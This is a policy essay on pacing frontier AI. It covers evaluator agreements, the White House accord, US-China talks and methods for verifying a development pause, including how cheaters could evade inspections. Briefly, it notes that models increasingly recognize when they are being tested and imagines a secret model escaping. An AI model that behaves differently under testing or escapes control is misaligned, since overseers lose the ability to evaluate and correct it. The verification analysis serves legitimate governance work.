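OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, while METR's first assessment there covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. He also pointed out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He does not think Anthropic has fully kept its promise either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he blames this on even well-meaning companies having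 intellectual property to hide.

Outsiders could make all these comparisons because the companies and evaluators had published names, dates and terms. They could not have compared the companies' speed in the same way. The evaluators mainly judge risks and safety practices, and Anthropic gives compute and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Rivals would use that information to estimate how fast a company was moving. OpenAI did later release figures on changes in its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a series of scores gives outsiders some idea of the pace of improvement.

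Eight weeks after Amodei's essay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The study cannot show whether Anthropic responded to the essay, because the speed-up dates from October 2025 and METR finished its work less than seven weeks after Amodei published. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, that the study began well before the pledge and is separate from it. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed and then slowed by a third, it would still be improving its models about 1.3 times as fast as it used to.

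### Why companies matched evaluators and not speed

Commercial interests could explain Anthropic's offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A leader benefits if everyone slows down and keeps their current position, and a company seeking investors benefits from a reputation for care. But Anthropic had more to lose than most if it slowed and the others did not, and it could have asked others to slow down without letting evaluators in. Karpf's argument is a good reason not to let the company set the pace, but it doesn't show that Amodei's concern was insincere.

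Competition for recruits gave OpenAI a reason to match the offer that had nothing to do with slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few have done so. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job, which would give competitors an exaggerated idea of its importance. OpenAI had a reason to match the offer whether or not the praise was sincere. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development.

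Competition for staff can spread practices that job candidates can see. It gives a company much less reason to cut back on experiments, because candidates would not know about the cut and the company would still fall behind. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, and outside evaluators were a way to do that.

Other companies offered less. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Outsiders can see that a model is late but not why. Meta also had a competitive reason to refuse a general slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says he thinks that Anthropic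 and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. A general slowdown would have made catching up even harder.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be the worst outcome for reciprocity, because research would continue at full speed where rivals couldn't see it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

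Even a willing company would have had trouble matching a slowdown, because nobody had defined one. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists some possible definitions. A company might agree to stay below certain capabilities, limit its computing power, or fix how it divides resources between serving current models and developing new ones. Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, adds that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. An agreement between companies to slow down might be illegal until the government approved it, though each company could still invite evaluators on its own.

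By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His second essay proposes requirements for risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development entirely. He says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Rivals could learn from his answer whether better verification could, in principle, win his support for a pause. It could if his only objection is that China might not stop, but not if he would refuse even a pause that everyone observed.

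### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures commit the companies to supervising their AI work but not to reducing it.

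All signatories to the accord accepted the same terms at once, so none had to move first. Outsiders can at least find out whether a company has appointed an auditor. The companies also had good reasons to sign besides safety: the administration was encouraging them to regulate themselves, and a voluntary accord was much less strict than the mandatory rules that some in Congress wanted. The accord may also have weakened the pledge that Altman had made seventeen days earlier, because OpenAI could now measure its agreements with evaluators against the accord instead of against full employee-like access.

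### How Washington and Beijing replied

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling it an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". On this view, American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept their lead.

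Amodei had given the Chinese some grounds for this suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he backed limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A Chinese official could reasonably have read this as an offer in which China would slow down, lose some of its chip supply and remain second. METR then reported that Anthropic had been getting faster. Nothing the official could check showed American AI development slowing, so China had nothing to match even if it had wanted to.

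Singer, who wrote the Carnegie piece with Leicht, does not expect the refusal to be permanent. He thinks it probably reflects the rivalry between the two countries, and that Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies find more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, an accident in a Chinese laboratory might do more to persuade Beijing to reciprocate than further American arguments would.

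### The exchange due by November

Two weeks after these refusals, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said "in November 2026". Neither text mentioned slowing down.

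Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that the two countries' AI dialogue had begun. He said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate AI session, so the exchange may have consisted of the leaders' own conversation.

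The main result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it in a CNBC interview on 20 November, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's wording is broader than Bessent's and does not mention military operations.

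Neither side can check such a promise from outside, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program approved an order. The promise also does not affect how fast either country develops AI, as Bessent said in his interview, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

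The leaders were just as far apart in public. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gave up little by taking this position, because China is behind the United States and joint safety work would bring it closer to American testing methods without requiring it to slow down.

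Each government may eventually learn more from the incident channel than it did from the summit. Accidents have already exposed unreleased models to the public, and a prompt warning from Washington or Beijing could reveal such models to the other government. But the government that sends the warning decides what to include. To report that a secret model had escaped, it would have to admit that the model existed, so it would be most tempted to stay silent about the systems its rival most wanted to know about.

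## What could make hidden progress visible, and at what price

When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, it could have proved this only by letting outsiders inspect its machines or records or interview its staff. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to carry out such checks. Inspectors could start interviewing staff and rewarding informants at short notice, but reliable ways of checking what chips have done will take years to build. Almost every method would also reveal something a rival could use against the company or country being inspected.

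### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what inspectors would have to check when a project uses thousands of chips for several months. Each developer or government would declare its large clusters and what it did with them, including the code, the training data and the resulting models. Secure hardware would keep the details confidential. An inspector would then have to confirm four things:

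- The declared work happened as described.
- The work obeyed the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- No large cluster is missing from the declaration.

A party that passes on all four points cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, but a cheater has to beat the inspectors on only one and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would spot a false declaration nine times in ten but a secret data center only once in ten, a well-informed cheater would build the data center, and the chance of detection would be about one in ten. Better checks at known sites therefore help only to the extent that inspectors can also find unknown ones.

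A pause is unusually hard to prove. A company can show that it ran a safety test by producing the records, but to show that it trained nothing, it has to account for everything its chips did.

### Six ways of checking declared chips

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six "layers". Each could in principle confirm all four points on its own, so an agreement that used several would have backups.

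| Layer | How it works | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Trust in the chips' designers and makers | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | Equipment inside the cluster, and traffic that inspectors can decrypt | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
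| Sensors | Meters record power use, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Equipment inside the cluster, plus the code and data | Needs new tests and secure clusters to run them on |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff see some of their employer's declarations and can report false ones | Regular private contact with staff | Ready, but of uncertain value |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff, on agreed subjects | Ready, but of uncertain value |
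| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | No consent | In use, but of uncertain value |

Several mediocre layers of verification could work well together. If three layers each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 66 percent of the time, just short of the two thirds that strict tit-for-tat requires. The true figure would be lower if one trick could defeat all three. But the layers also protect one another, because a state that tampers with chips needs engineers, who could reveal it. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told the researchers that many people inside a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

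Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet.

### Repeating parts of a training run

The third layer shows most clearly how an inspector could check a claim about computing. Suppose two rivals have agreed to train only small, approved models, and one declares that a cluster of 10,000 chips spent 90 days training such a model. The inspector wants to know whether the chips spent some of that time on something else. The numbers here are illustrative, but the method follows Baker and colleagues' outline:

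1. The developer saves the state of its model 1,000 times during the run and deposits these copies with the code and data. It has to do this before it knows which parts the inspector will test, or it could prepare only those.
2. The inspector picks 20 of the 1,000 intervals between copies at random.
3. For each chosen interval, the inspector loads the earlier copy on a separate, secure cluster and repeats the training with the declared code and data. This takes 2 percent of the original computation, or about 18 days on 1,000 chips.
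4. The inspector compares the result with the developer's later copy. The two should match approximately.
5. The inspector uses power readings from the original cluster to estimate how much computing it did in the 90 days, and checks that the declared run accounts for nearly all of it.

If the developer had invented 10 percent of the intervals, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 88 percent of the time. If it had invented only 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent. A developer might also construct copies that pass the test without having done the training. Researchers know about this trick but still need better ways to detect it.

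The power readings catch a different kind of cheating, in which the developer does the declared training but runs other work alongside it. The declared run would then look suspiciously slow, the chips would use more power than it needed, or the pattern of power use would be wrong. But these estimates have a margin of error. If it were 5 percent, 500 of the 10,000 chips could do secret work without standing out, enough to run about 60 of Barnett's eight-chip experiments at once. A site with 100,000 chips could hide about 600 such experiments.

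So this check could expose a secret frontier run on known chips, but not secret research. Baker and colleagues say that sensors and taps suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction. Higher precision might take a device for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Inspecting research

Of Scher's 28 mechanisms, four show the range of ways to see research itself.

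Resident auditors are the most familiar option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The body that checks an AI agreement could similarly place auditors in each leading laboratory to watch daily work and confirm that nobody was doing forbidden research. A government could order this at home without inventing anything. Inspectors could instead request records as needed. Scher thinks companies would accept this more easily, but it provides weaker evidence. AI auditors would still lack a definition of forbidden research, whereas nuclear inspectors have a reactor to look at and a detailed rulebook.

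AI-assisted code review would show human inspectors less, because an AI system would read all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only whether it had found something relevant, such as a new training method. Programmers already use similar tools to look for bugs. It is harder to prove to an outsider that the system has reviewed all the code and to make sure that nobody can trick it. False alarms would also reduce confidentiality. If a company made 2,000 code changes a day and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a person would have to look at two irrelevant pieces of proprietary code every day.

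Testing for unexplained gains requires the least access. If two rivals have frozen compute and research, their models should stop improving, so independent testers could examine the newest models at intervals and ask for an explanation if scores rose. Scher suggests this for cases where governments will not accept much inspection. But a rival that cheats can keep its best model away from the testers, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Researchers also cannot yet predict well how much capability a given amount of compute and research should produce, so a rise in scores is only a reason to investigate.

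The rise might also be small. Anthropic's models have lately gained about 29 points a year on its capability index. A company improving at 40 percent of that rate would gain about 3 points in three months, less than twice the gap between Anthropic's private and public models of the same date.

Of the four, only whistleblower rewards could expose a project that inspectors do not suspect exists. Scher would pay informants as American financial regulators do. Baker and colleagues add that staff should see some of what their employer has declared, since they can report a false declaration only if they know about it. Inspectors should also meet staff regularly in person, so that a government could not easily silence the staff.

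The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 20 people it would be 18 percent, and a state would choose the 20 it trusted most. The number of people a secret project needs will also fall as AI systems take over the work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheat could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another possible informant.

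### Inspecting data and internal use

Data is harder to police than code because it is difficult to say what counts as an improvement. Scher proposes that inspectors log the data used in each training run and check it against specific limits, such as a cap on AI-generated data. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm that a developer trained a model on the data it declared, but none is ready for use. Even a perfect check would apply only when training took place, so a company could spend a pause writing exercises and building simulated tasks, then train on them the day the pause ended.

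The most advanced method in use for examining internal models is the embedded evaluator, such as METR's team at Anthropic. METR's work there has produced better evidence about unreleased models than outsiders could collect, but its assignment was to judge risk and the pace of progress. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise needs to find out quickly whether the developer has kept its promise, which is a simpler question.

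An evaluator could tell rivals whether a developer was keeping within limits without revealing much else. Each week it could report whether the developer had started a training run above an agreed size and whether internal research had stayed within an agreed share of the developer's computing. The developer could keep the evidence confidential but would need to give up the right to edit the reports. METR already has a limited version of this protection, since it can say whether its findings rest on material that Anthropic removed. The evaluator would still know only about the activities and buildings it had access to.

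Reporting duties would cover what a few evaluators cannot watch. In the United States, chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts every quarter and face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher suggests a similar duty for research, but the reports would have to come much faster than quarterly accounts. If OpenAI had been required to announce its September pause within a day of starting it and within a day of ending it, a rival could have matched its 11 days instead of pausing for 28.

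Speed matters even more for violations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article that proposes a joint secretariat, points out that discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He wants records that inspectors can check during training and a quick procedure for challenging them.

Baker and colleagues would also require cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own machines and territory, since they should notice them before a foreign inspector does. If a government failed to report a violation it should have seen, others could treat that as evidence that it was involved.

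Monitoring what AI systems do for their own developer would reveal more. AI companies already run classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for prohibited uses, and could also scan for AI research. Scher thinks this would be easy, but that proving to outsiders that the scan covered everything would be difficult. Users might disguise forbidden work. Because relatively few chips can run a useful number of AI systems doing research, the method would give real confidence only if it covered nearly all the chips in the world that could run them.

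### What inspection gives away

All this access has a price, and for governments the largest part is security. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out the problem as a game between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. The deal saves the two states S between them by sparing them an arms race, and the rival can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. Success would leave the cheat better off than punishment by G, the effort costs k, and d is the weight on the next period. The state has no reason to cheat if:

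d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ dλG − k

The left side is the reward it would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. It loses the reward either way if the rival finds out, and success reveals the cheating too. The right side is what it can expect to gain. With illustrative values of d = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.09, the detection rate has to rise steeply as cheating gets easier:

| Chance that secret work succeeds in a period (λ) | Detection rate needed (τ) |
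|---|---|
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 92% |

This is the minimum that inspectors must see. Coe and Vaynman add a maximum, because the same access may help the rival win a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The two states can agree only if the minimum is below the maximum. The minimum rises if AI systems speed up secret research, and the maximum falls if inspectors see more valuable secrets on each visit.

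In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected state would open itself up until detection was certain enough. Fear of cheating therefore can't alone explain why arms control is rare, and Coe and Vaynman attribute its rarity to the other secrets inspectors would learn. The model may not fit AI research, because it assumes that a state can show its compliance by allowing enough inspection. A government could admit inspectors to every declared laboratory and still be unable to show them that nobody was running an experiment on eight chips somewhere else.

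The strongest historical evidence comes from Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed Washington would use them to help overthrow it. Inspectors could therefore never reassure the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where verifying limits would have required inspections. Soviet fears of espionage in the 1963 test ban talks fit the same pattern.

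How much a visit reveals depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a country that has a free press and civilian-owned facilities to one where the government conceals much of public life and the military runs the facilities. Inspectors in the first country learn little that they could not have read in a newspaper, while inspectors in the second may learn about the condition of the army or the stability of the government. Inspections would therefore put more of the Chinese state's secrets at risk than the American state's. But American laboratories are ahead, and a Chinese inspector who saw their code would learn what Chinese developers now try to work out by copying released models.

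### Where permitted and forbidden work look alike

The problem is worst where an inspector cannot tell allowed from forbidden activity without looking closely. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tested this idea on 24 military technologies by assessing how easily an observer could distinguish each one's military and civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy relied on it. Five were widely used and had military and civilian uses that were hard to tell apart: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since about 1970. States failed to agree on limits for nearly all of them. The exception was a ban on biological weapons, and it had no adequate way to check compliance.

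The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American officials believed verification would require inspections but feared that inspections would expose their most sensitive military systems.

Missiles and space rockets, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, partly because missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were putting their missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. American analysts could now distinguish the two, Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better satellites also helped,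 but improved relations alone would not explain the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will be like the anti-satellite weapons. For reciprocal restraint, inspectors would have to make a different distinction, between serving today's models and developing better ones. Part of this is easier, because a training run on 100,000 chips leaves traces in power use and network traffic that serving customers may not. Research is harder to distinguish, because an AI agent that fixes a customer's software and one that improves its developer's training code may run on the same chips and write similar programs. To tell them apart, an inspector has to read what they are writing, which is what a developer most wants to protect.

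Developers could make permitted work look different from prohibited work, as was done with rockets. Inference-only chips would do this in hardware. A simpler step would be to do research and serve customers in separate buildings, so that an inspector could check one without entering the other. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible as one of its best practices. None of this would help with work that a company moved to an undeclared building.

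### How better analysis helps spies too

AI may make the trade-off harder to manage. Better analysis could help inspectors detect a forbidden training run from many weak clues, but Daley warns that the same analysis would extract secrets from data that a government had thought harmless. Records of when chips were available or broken, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's computing was and how fast it could mobilize. A state deciding what data to hand over also has to consider what a rival might use AI to learn from it in five years, and it will tend to assume the worst.

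Daley describes a loop. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the first government's fear. Better monitoring technology can speed up the loop, because each side knows that the other's analysts have become more capable.

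The argument is persuasive as a warning, but it rests on Cold War cases rather than findings about any AI agreement. It applies less to short exchanges of simple facts, such as a weekly yes-or-no report, which gives only 52 answers a year. A rival could still work out when large runs started and stopped, but under reciprocal restraint the two sides have agreed to share that information. The danger grows with each additional fact that inspectors collect to confirm the answer.

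Monitoring would also burden researchers and company staff. Scher's list includes software that tracks employees, secure phone-free rooms, and lie detector tests, which scientists have not found reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use such tools for political repression. Baker and colleagues worry that inspection would concentrate information and power. They would require several parties to approve before anyone could use monitoring equipment to shut down chips.

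### Ways to show compliance and little else

The most direct answer to the security problem is to have machines do the inspecting, as in code review that returns only a verdict. Cryptographic protocols can also limit what a proof reveals. Daley proposes a general rule, which he calls filterability: the inspected side should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement while a hostile state is trying to break it.

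A second option is a data center that both sides trust, where an inspector could repeat a training run without taking the model home. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so it could be sure that the results were genuine. The inspected side would control the space around that room. It could block radio signals, search people as they left, and let only a short result out. A bribed guard could defeat these protections, but a developer already runs that risk in its own buildings.

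The chips are a harder problem because the inspector may need the same kind the developer used to repeat a run accurately, and the developer's side may have tampered with the design. Inspectors could ask the developer to convert its code for different chips, or imitate the suspect chip in software, but one expert estimated the overhead of imitation at about 10,000 times. The building would also hold copies of several rivals' most valuable models, making it an obvious target for spies.

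Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about such a system, even though they deliberately start from pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that methods improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The system would combine purpose-built checking devices in data centers with a jointly verified data center for confidential tests. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons.

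This is an expert judgment about equipment that nobody has yet built and attacked at scale. The pessimistic assumptions make it more credible, but they also imply that inspectors would have to cover more sites. As better methods shrink the cluster a given run needs, both small and giant data centers would need the checking devices.

Five years may also be too long to wait. Benjamin Todd projects that AI systems will do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing the methods for verifying a complete nuclear test ban, and he wants AI engineers to work in short cycles, starting with trials that need no treaty. Until better tools exist, governments that want to verify restraint would have to rely mostly on people, records and simple power readings.

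Imperfect tools will produce ambiguous findings. Baker and colleagues would respond to these in steps: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, closer inspection of one site, a temporary halt there, and finally a partial penalty. That would let a suspicious government respond without going straight back to a full race. But each step also gives the inspector more access, so a government could use accusations to spy.

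### What stays hidden under every method

Suppose two rivals accepted every check described here. Inspectors would still miss several things:

| Hidden input | When inspectors could see it | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | When a developer uses a new method on monitored chips | Ideas that researchers test on a few chips elsewhere and save for later |
| Data | When a developer trains a model on it | Exercises and simulated tasks that it stores for the end of the pause |
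| Internal deployment | When the models run on monitored chips | Copies running on undeclared chips |
| Talent | When researchers talk, travel or change jobs | Small, trusted teams, and AI systems doing their work |

Most of what remains hidden is preparation. If the pause had a known end date, a cheat could save its better methods and data and use them legally once the pause ended. An agreement could reduce that advantage by keeping the code and data checks in place for some months after training resumed. A rival would then at least learn how much the other side had saved up before deciding whether to pause again.

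An undeclared data center would be a worse gap, because a cheat could prepare and train there. Baker and colleagues do not think any system can indefinitely prevent violations involving a fixed amount of compute. They would use inspections to give governments time to prepare for each new capability before it spreads.

### Whether two companies could accept more than two states

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that companies should find inspection easier than states do. An American AI company's sites contain few secrets about the army or the stability of the government, unless it does defense work in the same place. If an inspector leaked what he learned, the company would lose money and perhaps its lead, but would not have to fear invasion. It could also sue, whereas two governments have no court above them that could punish a leak.

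Two companies can also hire the same inspector. METR already works inside Anthropic and has signed an agreement with OpenAI. It could in principle tell both companies whether each had kept a promise without revealing what it had seen in their files. Accountants who audit competing firms do something similar. METR would need the same kinds of access at both companies, a common definition of slowing down, and permission to publish its answer. Neither company has agreed to that. Researchers who had seen one company's methods would still know them when they inspected the other, so METR would have to use separate teams or rely heavily on automated checks.

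Companies are worse placed than states in one respect. Vaynman and Volpe assume that states mainly want to protect their military forces and care about trade secrets second, but an AI developer's most valuable secret is its training methods. Anthropic excluded the architecture of its models from METR's access, although METR is not a competitor. Chemical companies also pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets when governments negotiated the treaty against chemical weapons. Rival developers will therefore probably accept evaluators, power readings and tests of finished models well before they let anyone read all their code.

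Two states would probably start with checks that keep foreigners away from the machines. They can watch construction by satellite and exchange advance notice of large training runs. They would find it much harder to accept foreign auditors in a laboratory, or a foreign AI reading its code, particularly if the laboratory also did military work.

The United States and China could avoid some of this by each inspecting its own companies and reporting to the other, so that neither saw the other's code. But a government that wanted to cheat could tell its inspectors to ignore violations, so each country would need evidence about the other's inspectors as well as its companies. A data center that both countries trusted could provide some of that evidence by repeating randomly chosen runs from each, but it could check only the runs that the governments had declared.
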